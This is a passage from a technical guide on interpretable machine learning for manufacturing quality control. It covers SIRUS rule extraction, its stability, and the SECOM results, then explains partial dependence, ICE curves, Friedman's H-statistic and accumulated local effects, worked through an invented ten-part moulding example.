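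The method first calculates the deciles of every variable on the whole data set and allows trees to split only at those values. Trees that would have split at 2.58 s and 2.62 s now often split at the same value, so the program can count the splits as the same. Dividing each variable into ten groups usually reduces accuracy very little.

Then it grows shallow trees, typically about ten times as many as a normal forest has, until a second run on the same data would return on average 95% of the same rules. Every node below the top of a tree becomes a rule with two outcomes, such as "if melt temperature is above 245 °C, then 60% defective, else 0%". The percentages are the shares of defective parts in the training data on each side of the limit.

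SIRUS computes the share of trees that contain each rule and keeps the rules above a frequency threshold. In a forest made up of the three invented trees, "melt temperature above 245 °C" occurs in trees B and C, a frequency of 2/3. "Packing time at most 2.0 s" occurs only in tree A, and the combination of hot melt and a packing time of at most 2.5 s occurs only in tree C, so both have a frequency of 1/3. A threshold of 0.5 removes tree A's useless rule, but also the combination, which is the rule that matches the ensemble's alarms. Long rules recur less often than short ones, so SIRUS mostly returns rules with one or two conditions.

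A threshold of 0.3 would keep all three. SIRUS then drops redundant rules. "At most 245 °C" splits the parts exactly as "above 245 °C" does, so SIRUS drops one of the two. It also drops any rule that it can calculate from more frequent ones. A tree with two levels of questions has six nodes below the top, and SIRUS keeps the rules from only three of them.

Finally, SIRUS averages the outcomes of the remaining rules. Part 5 gets 60% from the temperature rule, 43% from the packing rule and 100% from the combination, an average of 68%. A part with a hot melt and only 1.5 s of packing gets 60%, 0% and 100%, an average of 53%, although the three trees give it their highest score. As with inTrees, the outcome of tree A's rule comes from three parts with a cool melt, so stable rules, like unstable ones, can be misleading about untried combinations.

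For numerical outcomes such as part weight, Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction*, replace the plain average with a weighted sum. They fit the weights by ridge regression, which shrinks them without forcing any to zero, and forbid negative weights. They attribute RuleFit's instability to the lasso, which selects among heavily overlapping rules, so that small changes in the data determine which of two overlapping rules it keeps.

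### What the stability theorem covers

Bénard and colleagues prove that SIRUS, run on two independent samples from the same process, returns the same list of rules with a probability that approaches 1 as the samples grow. SIRUS splits only on deciles, so the number of possible rules is finite. With more data, each rule's frequency in the forest approaches a fixed value that depends only on the process. The list stops changing once every estimated frequency is on the correct side of the threshold.

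The theorem has four conditions:

- Each tree trains on a subsample that keeps growing but becomes a vanishing share of the whole data set.
- The number of trees grows without limit.
- The variables are continuous, and every combination of values can occur.
- No rule's long-run frequency equals the threshold exactly.

An analyst can meet the theorem's conditions on subsamples and trees, but factory data often violate its condition on the variables. On the control-panel line with eight machine setups, for example, nearly every combination of settings is impossible rather than rare. SIRUS still runs on such data, but the proof doesn't cover them. The theorem also doesn't give the sample size needed, and a rule whose frequency is just above the threshold can keep appearing and disappearing for a long time.

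The theorem also does not guarantee stability when the process drifts, since the samples then come from different processes. This is an advantage, because a stable method's rules should change when the process does. If an engineer has seen the same list of rules for six months, a new list is a reason to investigate.

### Six rules for 590 variables

The manufacturing test of SIRUS used SECOM, a public data set from a semiconductor line. It has 1,567 production units with 590 measurements each, and 104 units failed. Bénard and colleagues replaced the missing values, about 5% of the total, with medians.

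They measured error as 1 minus AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen good unit gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5. SIRUS had an error of 0.30 and a random forest 0.29, while a pruned single tree had 0.48, hardly better than guessing. Node harvest reached 0.32 with 36 rules, and SIRUS needed only these six:

| Condition | Failure rate if met | Failure rate otherwise |
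|---|---|---|
| V60 below 5.51 | 4.2% | 16.6% |
| V104 below −0.00868 | 3.9% | 13.0% |
| V349 below 0.0356 | 5.4% | 17.8% |
| V206 below 12.7 | 5.4% | 17.8% |
| V65 below 26.1 | 5.5% | 17.2% |
| V60 below 5.51 and V349 below 0.0356 | 3.5% | 16.4% |

Stability was 0.72, so two rule lists from the cross-validation shared four or five rules on average. Five variables out of 590 are few enough for engineers to investigate.

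The scores range only from 4.6%, for a unit that meets every condition, to 16.5%, for one that meets none. At the default threshold of 0.5 the model would never flag a unit, but its scores are useful for deciding which units to check first. An error of 0.30 is also poor, so SIRUS matched the forest on a problem where the forest itself didn't do well.

Bénard and colleagues also compared the methods on 19 other public data sets. SIRUS had the best average rank for stability, with values between 0.55 and 0.87, while RuleFit ranged from 0.09 to 0.69. RuleFit was more accurate on average. Where a forest was nearly perfect, short recurring rules could be much less accurate. On the Wilt data set, the forest's error was 0.007 and SIRUS's was 0.11. Single trees were sometimes stable, giving the same rules in every fit on two of the data sets.

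### After SIRUS

SIRUS selects rules because they recur, without checking how well they predict together. Liu (2025), in *MOSS*, shows the resulting loss of accuracy on one galaxy data set, using nine rules and five different training samples. SIRUS selected two of the same rules from all five samples, and its list had an R² of 0.74. RuleFit reached 0.85, but none of its rules were selected every time. MOSS selected four of the same rules every time and reached 0.83.

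MOSS starts from the same kind of counted rules, then uses a solver to search for the set with the smallest prediction error whose total frequency stays above a floor. Gradually lowering the floor gives a series of lists, from the most stable to the most accurate, and the analyst picks one. In tests with 15 rules on about 30 data sets, SIRUS was the most stable method and nearly the least accurate. With a high floor, MOSS was about as stable as SIRUS on 24 of the data sets, and its R² there was 10% higher on average. Compared with FIRE, an accurate competing method, MOSS had a 2% lower R² and was almost three times as stable. The tests covered only numerical outcomes, so they apply to part weight but not to pass-or-fail verdicts.

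Others have also worked on the trade-off between stability and predictive power. Bertsimas and Digalakis choose the more stable trees from a large collection of candidates. In six medical case studies, this improved stability by 38% and reduced predictive power by 4.6%. Bonasera and Carrizosa reward rules whose conditions recur across the forest. *S-SIRUS* (2024) adapts SIRUS to measurements that depend on location.

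CRAN removed the original SIRUS package on 15 January 2026, three days after it removed inTrees, and Mairhöfer and colleagues had to get it from the archive. They trained SIRUS as a surrogate on a forest's predictions, and for numerical outcomes it used much the same variables as the forest. They did not test it on classification because the package accepts only two classes, coded as numbers, though a pass-or-fail column meets that requirement.

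### Whether to skip the ensemble

SIRUS was designed as a model in its own right, and on SECOM it made the forest unnecessary. The ensemble may be unnecessary on other data too. In Obregon's 2026 benchmark, the random forest beat a single tuned tree by only 0.023 in average macro-F1. The rules that RuleCOSI+ extracted from the forest kept about a quarter of that lead, and RCProb's kept none. With boosting, the ensemble reached 0.859 against the tree's 0.828, while RuleCOSI+'s rules reached 0.838 and RCProb's 0.829. However, the tree had more conditions in total than either rule list, and the percentages in its leaves were nearly as overconfident as RuleCOSI+'s.

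Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case for dropping the ensemble. Rudin rejects the idea that a more accurate model must be less interpretable. When the columns of a table have clear meanings, simple and complex classifiers often perform about equally well once the data are in good order. On a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York City, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. The larger gains came from reading the models, finding errors in the data and correcting them. Interpretable models could also help find errors in factory records, such as wrong units and late columns.

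Rudin also argues that an explanation that matches the ensemble 90% of the time is wrong about it in a tenth of cases, and the user doesn't know which. Even when it predicts the same answers, it may use different variables. When something goes wrong, the engineer has two models to troubleshoot. If the explanation matched perfectly, nobody would need the ensemble. For example, a factory that needed only the yes-or-no answer from the three invented trees could discard them and keep the exact rule.

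*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) connects this to the Rashomon effect, in which many different models predict about equally well. Having many such models makes trees unstable, but it is also a reason to expect that some of them are simple enough to read.

The accuracy claim doesn't hold everywhere. *XNNTab* (2025) compares single trees with XGBoost on seven data sets, and the tree's macro-F1 was 0.015 to 0.19 lower. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which ensembles were more accurate than readable models, but by a limited margin. The SECOM results are the strongest evidence against relying on one tree, but they support Rudin's wider argument, because six readable rules did almost as well as the forest.

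A general ranking is also not enough to choose a simple model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. For numerical outcomes, the methods that usually performed best were explainable boosting machines, which add up a separate curve for each variable, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. For classification, the ranking was not stable, and the characteristics of a data set did not predict which method would perform best.

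Instability counts against a single tree, but it is a weak reason to prefer extracted rules. In tests by Bénard and colleagues, RuleFit's lists were less stable than those of single trees. The engineer has to measure the stability of whichever list the plant uses.

Rudin's argument is weakest when an ensemble is already in use on the production line. An inspector who wants to know why the ensemble stopped a batch needs a description of that ensemble, not of a new tree trained on the inspection records. If the description is a set of extracted rules, the analyst can count how often the rules and the ensemble agree on unseen parts, including on alarms. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports the critics' view that any match between a post-hoc explanation and the model is "merely a matter of chance", which overstates the problem for extracted rules. But a high count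 does not show that the rules and the ensemble use the same variables, so that part of Rudin's objection stands.

Mairhöfer and colleagues recommend the simplest stable model that performs about as well as more flexible ones. For a factory, the advice becomes a short procedure:

1. If an ensemble is already in use and people need its alarms explained, extract rules from it now and check them. Carry on with the steps below anyway, since a readable replacement may exist.
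2. Train an ensemble, a pruned tree and a short list of recurring rules on the same data, split by run or date. For numerical outcomes, add an explainable boosting machine.
3. Set the alarm threshold from the costs, and compare the models by the cost of their errors. Decide beforehand how much extra cost a readable model is worth.
4. Refit each readable model that is within that limit on resampled data and on separate months. Put the limits on a common grid, calculate the Dice–Sorensen index, and show the engineers two of the lists side by side. If they would act differently on each, reject the model.
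5. Use the simplest model that remains. If none does, run the ensemble and extract rules from it.

On SECOM, the single tree would fail at the third step and the six rules would probably pass, so there would be no ensemble to explain. The carpet maker would face a closer decision. Its forest was only modestly better than a readable tree, and with so few batches, either model's rules could change a good deal by the following year.

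## Drawing and reading partial dependence curves

A partial dependence curve plots the model's score against a variable, so it shows how much the score changes when a part crosses a limit. An engineer who can change the packing time by a few tenths of a second needs to know this, and a rule list gives only the limits and the resulting classifications.

### Set, predict, average

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, the paper that introduced gradient boosting, defined the curve as an average. For a variable set to the value v, the partial dependence is

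PD(v) = [f(v, c₁) + f(v, c₂) + … + f(v, cₙ)] / n

Here f is the model's score, n is the number of parts and cᵢ stands for the recorded values of all the other variables for part i. Greenwell (2017), in *pdp*, a guide to an R package of that name, gives the procedure:

1. Choose a value, such as a packing time of 1.5 s.
2. Copy the table and overwrite every part's packing time with that value.
3. Run the model on the altered copy and average the scores.
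4. Repeat for the other values and plot the averages.

When packing time is set to 1.5 s for all ten parts in the example, tree A votes "defect" on every part. Trees B and C also vote "defect" on the five parts with a melt temperature above 245 °C. These five hot parts therefore score 1 and the five cool parts score 1/3, for an average of 0.67. The same calculation at two other packing times completes the table.

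| Packing time | Each cool-melt part | Each hot-melt part | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 1/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2.2 s | 0 | 2/3 | 0.33 |
| 3.0 s | 0 | 1/3 | 0.17 |

For melt temperature, the curve has a single step at 245 °C. Up to that temperature, only tree A can vote "defect", and it does so for parts 1, 2 and 3, so the average is 0.10. Above 245 °C, the average is 0.63.

Each point on the curve is an average over all the parts, with packing time set to the same value, and not only over the parts that really had that packing time. Parts 1, 2 and 3, the ones with short packing, have an average score of 0.33, half the value on the curve, because they also had a cool melt. Friedman averaged over all the parts because averaging only those with a given value would mix the variable's own effect with the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. The drawback is that half of the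 altered parts at 1.5 s combine short packing with a hot melt, which no recorded part does. Accumulated local effects (ALE) curves, which the next section covers, avoid most such combinations.

### One curve per part

The columns for cool and hot parts in the table are individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* as a companion to partial dependence. The partial dependence curve is the average of all the ICE curves.

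An average curve can suggest an alarm limit that applies to no actual part. The three-tree model raises an alarm when the score is above 0.5, which happens for hot parts at packing times up to 2.5 s and never for cool parts. The average curve drops below 0.5 at 2.0 s, so an engineer reading only that curve might wrongly conclude that packing for longer than 2.0 s prevents alarms.

The average can also hide an effect completely. Goldstein and colleagues trained a boosted ensemble on 1,000 artificial cases in which one variable raised the outcome in about half the cases and lowered it by the same amount in the others. The partial dependence curve was nearly flat, while the ICE curves formed an X. Something similar could happen on a line that moulds two products if higher holding pressure improved one and harmed the other.

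If all the ICE curves have the same shape and differ only in height, the variable does not interact with any other. In the ten-part example, every part's score falls by 1/3 between 1.5 and 2.2 s, when tree A's vote disappears. Between 2.2 and 3.0 s, only the hot parts' scores fall, by another 1/3, when tree C's vote disappears. This difference between the hot parts and the rest is the interaction, and it comes entirely from tree C, the only tree that splits on both variables.

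With thousands of parts, the individual curves overlap too much to compare. Goldstein and colleagues subtract from each curve its value at a common point, usually the variable's lowest or highest recorded value, so that all the curves equal zero there. They also colour the curves by a second variable. In a model of house prices in Boston, the average curve for the age of the homes was largely flat. Centring and colouring the individual curves showed that predicted prices rose with age in districts where homes had many rooms and fell with age in the others. Colouring the packing-time curves by melt temperature would separate the hot and cool parts in the same way.

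They also put a dot on each curve at the part's recorded value. For the five hot parts, every dot lies at 2.2 s or later, so the left end of their curves shows predictions for parts nobody has made. When defects are rare, it makes sense to draw the curves of all flagged parts and only a random sample of the rest, since a purely random sample might contain no flagged parts.

### Two variables at once

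A two-variable plot sets both variables for every part and shows the average prediction as a coloured map. The invented model has only two variables, so its map shows the score for every combination. As packing time increases, the score is 1, 2/3 and 1/3 across the hot half, and 1/3, 0 and 0 across the cool half. In a larger model, the map averages over the remaining variables. Friedman used such maps on 13,317 garnets to study how titanium concentration depended on gallium and zirconium. The predicted concentration hardly changed with either element when the other was at its lowest value, and changed more as the other increased. Separate curves for the two elements would have shown this less clearly.

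A table with 45 variables has 990 pairs, too many to inspect. Friedman's H-statistic ranks them by measuring how badly the two separate curves, added together, reproduce the two-variable map:

H² = Σ [PD(tᵢ, Tᵢ) − PD(tᵢ) − PD(Tᵢ)]² / Σ PD(tᵢ, Tᵢ)²

The sums run over the parts, after subtracting from each of the three functions its own average. Part 5, for example, has a score of 2/3, which is 0.333 above the average of the ten parts. The packing curve at 2.2 s is 0.033 below its average and the temperature curve at 250 °C is 0.267 above its average, for a total of 0.233. The difference of 0.100 between the score and this total is the interaction for that part. The squared differences for all ten parts add up to 0.056 and the denominator is 0.444, so H² is 0.125 and H is 0.35. An eighth of the variation in the scores therefore comes from the interaction.

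H measures interaction as a share of the two variables' joint effect, so it also depends on their separate effects. Tree C alone has an H² of 0.31. Adding trees A and B leaves the interaction unchanged but adds separate effects of packing time and temperature, which lowers H² to 0.125. *REPID* (2022) shows that the pair with the highest H may therefore not have the strongest interaction.

The opposite problem arises when variables have almost no effect, because the denominator of H is then close to zero. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) trained a random forest on 1,000 simulated cases in which only one pair of variables interacted. H was high for that pair, but also for several pairs of pure noise variables. These false interactions mostly disappeared with the undivided version of H, which measures the interaction in the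 units of the prediction. In the ten-part example, the undivided value (the root of the mean squared gap) is about 0.07 on the 0-to-1 score scale. The undivided version ranks interactions better for a factory table with dozens of columns that have almost no effect.

*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) points out that there is also no agreed value of H that counts as a strong interaction. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020), an overview for banks, recommends also checking the two-variable plot to see whether the interaction makes sense. An analyst with more time can compare H with the values that arise by chance. To get these, the analyst fits a model without interactions, then repeatedly generates artificial outcomes from it, trains the usual ensemble on them and calculates H. *Explainable AI for Correct Root Cause Analysis of Product Quality*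 applied the statistic to the settings of a real moulding machine.

### Probability or log-odds

The vertical axis can show a probability p or its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Boosted classifiers usually add up their trees' outputs in log-odds, and the choice affects what counts as an interaction. *Additive Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification*

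In a model without interactions, a change in one variable shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every part, but the shift in probability differs from part to part. An increase of 1 in log-odds takes one part from 1% to 2.7% and another from 30% to 54%. ICE curves for the same model can therefore be parallel in log-odds but spread apart in probability.

Averaging predictions as probabilities gives a different result from averaging them as log-odds. Two parts with defect probabilities of 1% and 50% have an average probability of 25.5%, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 9%. Probability is better for estimating how many parts will fail, provided that the scores are well calibrated, while log-odds are better for finding which variables interact inside a boosted model.

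Software defaults may determine the units of the curve. According to the reference page for *partial_dependence*, a function in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, the fast method always uses the model's raw output, which for a boosted classifier is the log-odds. Random forest classifiers don't support that method, so their curves show probabilities. An analyst who compares the two models with default settings therefore gets curves in different units. For one family of boosted models, the fast method also leaves out the starting prediction, which shifts the whole curve by a constant.

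### Which parts, and which values

The height of a partial dependence curve depends on which parts are averaged. Over the five hot parts, the packing-time curve runs 1, 2/3, 1/3, and over the five cool parts it runs 1/3, 0, 0. If next month's parts are mostly hot, a curve computed from them will be higher even though the model is the same. The analyst should therefore choose the parts deliberately, for example last month's output of one product, and write the choice on the plot.

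In scikit-learn, averaging a partial dependence curve over data other than the training set requires the slower method. *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, in the scikit-learn user guide, explains that the fast method takes only the plotted values from the table the analyst supplies and always averages over the training data. If the training set contained synthetic defects from SMOTE, the average includes them.

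A sample of parts is often enough to draw the curves. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, suggest drawing them from 100 cases and again from 200, and using more if the two sets of curves differ. A small sample is risky on a line with rare defects, because 100 random parts may include none made under the unusual conditions that cause the defects.

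Friedman marked the deciles of the variable along the bottom of each plot to show where the data are thin. For a two-variable map, Greenwell's package can restrict the plot to the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the recorded points. In the ten-part example, the hull excludes almost all of the corner with short packing and a hot melt, where the model gives its highest score. Marks along the packing-time axis would not reveal this gap in the data, because three parts do have short packing.

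By default, scikit-learn plots partial dependence at up to 100 equally spaced values between a variable's 5th and 95th percentiles. In Hong and colleagues' table of 7,990 windscreen mouldings, about 800 parts could lie outside that range for any one variable, eleven times the number that failed. The plot could miss a fault that appears only at extreme temperatures, so for quality control the range should cover all the recorded values.

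The spacing of the points matters because a tree ensemble's prediction is flat between split points and jumps at each one. If an analyst calculates the packing-time curve only at 1.5, 2.2 and 3.0 s and joins the points with straight lines, the curve shows 0.48 at 1.9 s, where the true average is 0.67, and the sharp drop at 2.0 s looks like a gentle slope. *WOODELF++* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) describes a similar case in fraud data, where even 100 evenly spaced values missed some of the jumps for transaction amount.

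Their solution is a "full" curve, which uses the model's own split points as the grid. The model has 66 split points for transaction amount, and they reproduce the curve exactly. For packing time in the invented model, the split points are 2.0 and 2.5 s, so one value in each of the three intervals is enough. Full curves also help to spot overfitting, which can appear as narrow spikes that make no physical sense.

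### Exact curves and a faster approximation

The direct method is slow because it reruns the model for every combination of value, variable and part. For 100 values, 45 variables and 7,990 parts, that comes to 36 million predictions, each of which uses every tree.

Friedman's shortcut calculates each point on the temperature curve from the trees alone. The program walks down each tree, and when a question is about temperature, it follows the branch that fits the chosen value. When a question is about another variable, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training parts that took it. It then takes the weighted average of the values in the leaves it reaches. The fast method in scikit-learn works this way.

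The shortcut can give the wrong value for tree C. Suppose the tree splits on temperature first and the chosen value is 250 °C. Five training parts followed the hot branch to the packing-time split, and two of them had at most 2.5 s of packing, so the shortcut gives 0.4. The exact value is 0.6, because six of all ten parts had at most 2.5 s. If the tree split on packing time first, the shortcut would also give 0.6, although both versions of the tree make identical predictions for every possible part. For the whole ensemble, the shortcut gives 0.57 above 245 °C, where the exact value is 0.63.

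The error arises because hot parts tend to have longer packing times, and the program counts packing times only among the hot parts. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues prove that more data does not necessarily remove such errors when variables are correlated. They compared the shortcut with exact calculation on 96 public data sets, and on 33 of them the importance of leading effects differed by more than 30%. Exact calculation on a sample of only 100 cases differed from the full calculation by that much on nine data sets. A curve from the shortcut can also change after retraining merely because the trees apply their splits in a different order.

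The FastPD program gets the exact answer by counting in advance. For each leaf, it records how many parts would arrive there if the questions about certain variables were removed. Without the temperature question, for example, six of the ten parts would reach the "defect" leaf of tree C. The program can then look up the count for every point on the curve instead of running the parts through the trees again.

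WOODELF++ does the same job path by path instead of tree by tree. Wettenstein and colleagues timed it on a fraud data set with 472,432 rows and 397 variables, using 100 trees of depth 6. The times below are for an ordinary processor and cover all the variables, except in the fourth row, which covers all pairs of variables.

| Task | scikit-learn | FastPD | WOODELF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact curves, 5 values each | 58.5 min | 99 s | 14.5 s |
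| Exact curves, 100 values each | 19 hours (estimate) | 99 s | 14.8 s |
| Full curves | 59.3 min | 98 s | 11.8 s |
| Exact two-variable maps, 5 × 5 values | 35 days (estimate) | 130 s | 19 s |
| Approximate curves, 5 values each | 3.3 s | – | 4.6 s |

Full curves take scikit-learn only slightly longer than five-value curves here because 100 trees of this depth contain at most 6,300 splits, or about 16 per variable. The gap between the programs is smaller on factory-sized tables. On a housing data set with 16,512 rows and eight variables, full curves took 63 seconds with the slower method and 1.9 seconds with WOODELF++. With 353 rows and five values per variable, scikit-learn was slightly faster. For a few variables and a few thousand parts, an analyst can read the split points from the trees and pass them to scikit-learn's exact method as the grid. The specialised programs are worth installing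 for two-variable maps of many pairs.

### The size of the step behind a rule

The rule "if melt temperature is above 245 °C and packing time is at most 2.5 s, then defect" gives two limits. The partial dependence curves for all parts show an average step of 0.53 at 245 °C and 0.17 at 2.5 s. The packing limit applies only above 245 °C, so the packing-time curve understates its effect there by averaging in cooler parts, for which the limit is irrelevant.

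A more useful curve averages only the parts that meet the rule's other conditions. Among the five hot parts, the average score drops from 2/3 to 1/3 at 2.5 s of packing. This drop is twice as large as the one in the overall curve and is enough to switch off the alarm. Among the six parts with at most 2.5 s of packing, the average score rises from 0.17 to 0.83 at 245 °C. The curve for hot parts also has a step at 2.0 s that the rule leaves out, and this step would help an inspector choose which alarms to check first.

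A large ensemble's curve usually has dozens of small steps near a limit instead of one big one. If the score declines gradually from 0.6 at 2.2 s to 0.4 at 2.8 s, a rule's limit of 2.487 s only marks where the score crosses 0.5. Moving the limit to 2.5 s hardly matters, and a machine set to 2.6 s is not much safer than one set to 2.4 s. If the score drops from 0.9 to 0.1 at 2.487 s, the analyst should find out why. The drop would make physical sense if the gate freezes at about that time, which BASF's method of weighing parts at increasing holding times could test. It could also come from only one batch of bad parts made at 2.48 s, which would show up in a scatter plot of the raw records, the plot engineers preferred in Gerling and colleagues' survey.

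## When partial dependence curves mislead

In the ten-part example, the packing-time curve starts at 0.67, above the alarm threshold of 0.5, although the three parts that actually had short packing score 1/3 and passed inspection. The curve starts that high only because it includes five altered parts that combine short packing with a hot melt. Each of these scores 1, but no recorded part has that combination, so the scores can't be checked against the data.

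### How trees fill an empty region

A model extrapolates when it predicts for a combination of values far from all its training data. A linear equation extends its straight line. A tree assigns every possible part to a leaf, so the leaves at the edge of the data also cover the empty region beyond it, and their predictions there are the values fitted to the parts at that edge.

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) trained a random forest on 200 simulated cases with two variables whose correlation was 0.9. Only the first variable affected the outcome. Where there were data, the forest's predictions depended almost entirely on the first variable. In the two corners without data, where one variable was high and the other low, they depended on both, because some trees filled a corner with an average from one end of the data and some with an average from the other end.

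Prediction errors on invented cases carry over into the partial dependence curve. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, fitted a tree with 100 leaves to 200 cases in which x₁ and x₂ were almost perfectly correlated and the true outcome was x₁ + x₂². The curve was much too high around x₁ = 0.2 because the average included invented cases with a small x₁ and a large x₂. For example, if the leaf that covers the point (0.2, 0.9) holds real cases from around (0.9, 0.9), it predicts about 1.7, while the true value is about 1.0.

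Hooker and Mentch argue that partial dependence curves mislead only when the model is flexible and its variables are correlated. For a fitted linear model, the curve is the correct straight line however strongly the variables are correlated. Even the combination is sometimes harmless. When Apley trained 6,000 boosted trees on census records of 30,162 people to predict high incomes, the partial dependence curves were nearly identical to curves from a method designed to avoid extrapolation.

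Factory records usually meet both conditions. A change of product changes many settings at once, as on the control-panel line with its eight setups. Technicians who raise one setting often adjust another to compensate. Measurements such as peak mould pressure depend on the settings, and neighbouring temperature sensors on a barrel tend to rise and fall together. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, call correlation the norm in large observational data sets, and a production log is one such data set. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) also warn, in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, that someone who controls a model or its data can alter either one to make the curve look harmless.

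### Counting the parts near each point

A scatter plot of two variables shows which combinations of their values occur in the data. The analyst can add the altered parts, whose packing time was replaced to compute the curve, in a second colour. For the first point of the packing-time curve, they form a vertical line at 1.5 s, and the upper half of that line, above 245 °C, lies in a region with no observed parts.

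With 45 variables there are too many pairs to plot, so it makes sense to start with the pairs that the ensemble tests on the same path. If no path tests both variables of a pair, their effects on the raw score add up, and untried combinations of the two do not change the shape of either curve.

A count is easier to print under a curve than a set of scatter plots. For each point on the curve, the program checks whether each altered part has a recorded part nearby. In the ten-part example, "nearby" means within 0.3 s and 5 °C.

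| Packing time | Curve | Altered parts with a recorded part nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 0.67 | 5 of 10 |
| 2.2 s | 0.33 | 10 of 10 |
| 3.0 s | 0.17 | 9 of 10 |

The exception at 3.0 s is part 1, whose melt, at 230 °C, was cooler than that of any part with long packing. A process engineer should choose the distances, because a difference of 5 °C may be trivial for the barrel but large for the mould. The count covers only two variables at a time, so it can miss a gap that appears only when three are combined.

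*RHALE* (2023) points out that ICE curves for single parts have the same weakness as the average, because they also include combinations of values that never occur. Hooker and Mentch drew each ICE curve as a solid line where the values were plausible given the case's other variables, and as a dotted line elsewhere. In the ten-part example, the curves of the five hot parts would become dotted below about 2 s, which is where they reach a score of 1.

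Leaving the unsupported parts out of the average creates a different error. Only the cool parts would remain at 1.5 s and nearly all ten at 3.0 s, so the curve would compare different groups of parts. The extreme version, which Friedman avoided, averages only the parts that really had each packing time. Their mean score is 0.33 up to 2.0 s, 0.44 between 2.0 and 2.5 s, and 0.25 beyond that. An engineer would conclude from this plot that cutting the packing time from 2.2 to 1.5 s lowers the risk of a defect. In the model, shortening the packing time never lowers any part's score, and the mean is lower at 1.5 s because those parts had a cooler melt.

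### Accumulated local effects

Apley's alternative, the accumulated local effects (ALE) curve, moves each part only a short distance. The program divides the variable's range into bins. For each part in a bin, it calculates the score with the variable set to the bin's upper edge and again with it set to the lower edge, leaving the other variables alone:

change in a bin = average over the parts in the bin of [f(upper edge, cᵢ) − f(lower edge, cᵢ)]

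The ALE curve's value at v is the sum of the changes in all the bins up to and including the one that contains v. For packing time, the edges at 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 s form three bins, so the sum has at most three terms.

| Bin | Parts | What happens to the scores | Average change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5–2.0 s | 1, 2, 3 | no vote changes | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0–2.5 s | 4, 5, 6 | all three lose tree A's vote | −1/3 | −1/3 |
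| 2.5–3.0 s | 7, 8, 9, 10 | the three hot parts lose tree C's vote | −1/4 | −7/12 |

Finally, the program shifts the curve so that its average over the parts is zero. The average of the running totals is −1/3, so the finished curve is 0.33 up to 2.0 s, 0 from 2.0 s to 2.5 s and −0.25 beyond that.

The effect of melt temperature largely cancels out of the ALE curve, because the method compares each part with itself at two nearby packing times and temperature contributes to both scores. The partial dependence curve has the same drop at 2.0 s, but its second drop is only 1/6, because it averages over all ten parts, half of which are hot. ALE uses only the four parts that really had long packing, and three of those are hot.

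ALE keeps the altered points close to real ones, which reduces extrapolation without removing it, as Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. To calculate the second change above, the program scores parts 5 and 6 at exactly 2.0 s, where a hot part gets all three votes. Two scores from the empty corner therefore enter the ALE curve too, though the program moved these parts by only 0.2 and 0.4 s. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of models that stand in for engineering simulations, slightly overstates ALE's reliance on real data when it describes the method as conditioned strictly on the observed data.

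Moving the edge from 2.0 s to 2.1 s removes the problem here. The drop of 1/3 then falls in the first bin, where the program measures it on the three cool parts. The second change becomes zero and the third stays at −1/4. The total is the same, and no score comes from the corner. In real data, repeating the calculation with slightly different edges is an easy way to check whether a step depends on one of them.

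### What ALE does not repair

ALE does not lower the starting height of the curve. Adding the model's average score of 1/3 to the finished ALE curve still gives 0.67 at short packing. That value represents a part with short packing and otherwise typical conditions, and the table has no such part. An ALE curve is only reliable for differences between nearby values, so it makes little sense to compare its height with the alarm threshold.

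The differences at each point along the curve also come from different manufactured parts. In the ten-part example, the left end depends on cool parts and the right end mostly on hot ones. Neither curve shows what happens to a hot part when the packing time falls to 1.5 s. This matters in practice because an engineer who starts to control two settings separately breaks the correlation between them, a possibility that Zhu and Apley raise. The machine then makes the kinds of parts that are missing from the old table. A few trial parts at those settings would supply the missing data.

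Small samples are a third weakness. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of curve in simulations with known true effects and found ALE especially sensitive to sample size. Each step of an ALE curve depends only on the parts in its own bin, and errors in the early steps carry through to the end. Hong and colleagues' table, with 7,990 parts and 71 failures, would have about 400 parts in each of 20 equal bins, but only three or four failures. With 100 bins, most would have one failure or none. Heiß and colleagues also found that drawing the curves from training data or held-out data made almost no difference, and that the larger sample mattered more. This favors using all the real parts when a table has few failures.

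ALE scores each part only twice, however many bins there are. On the census data, Apley's ALE curves took about 9 seconds each, compared with about 9 minutes for partial dependence. This speed is less of an advantage now that specialised programs for tree ensembles, such as WOODELF++, also compute exact partial dependence quickly.

For pairs of variables, Apley's ALE plots black out the cells that contain no training cases, much as Greenwell's package trims a partial dependence map to the convex hull of the training data. The remaining cells need careful reading because they show only the interaction between the two variables, with each variable's own effect subtracted. In the census model, the plotted value for 75-year-olds fell as their working hours rose from 35 to 80 a week. Their predicted chance of a high income still increased, because the separate effect of hours was larger than the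 drop.

### Opposite effects that cancel

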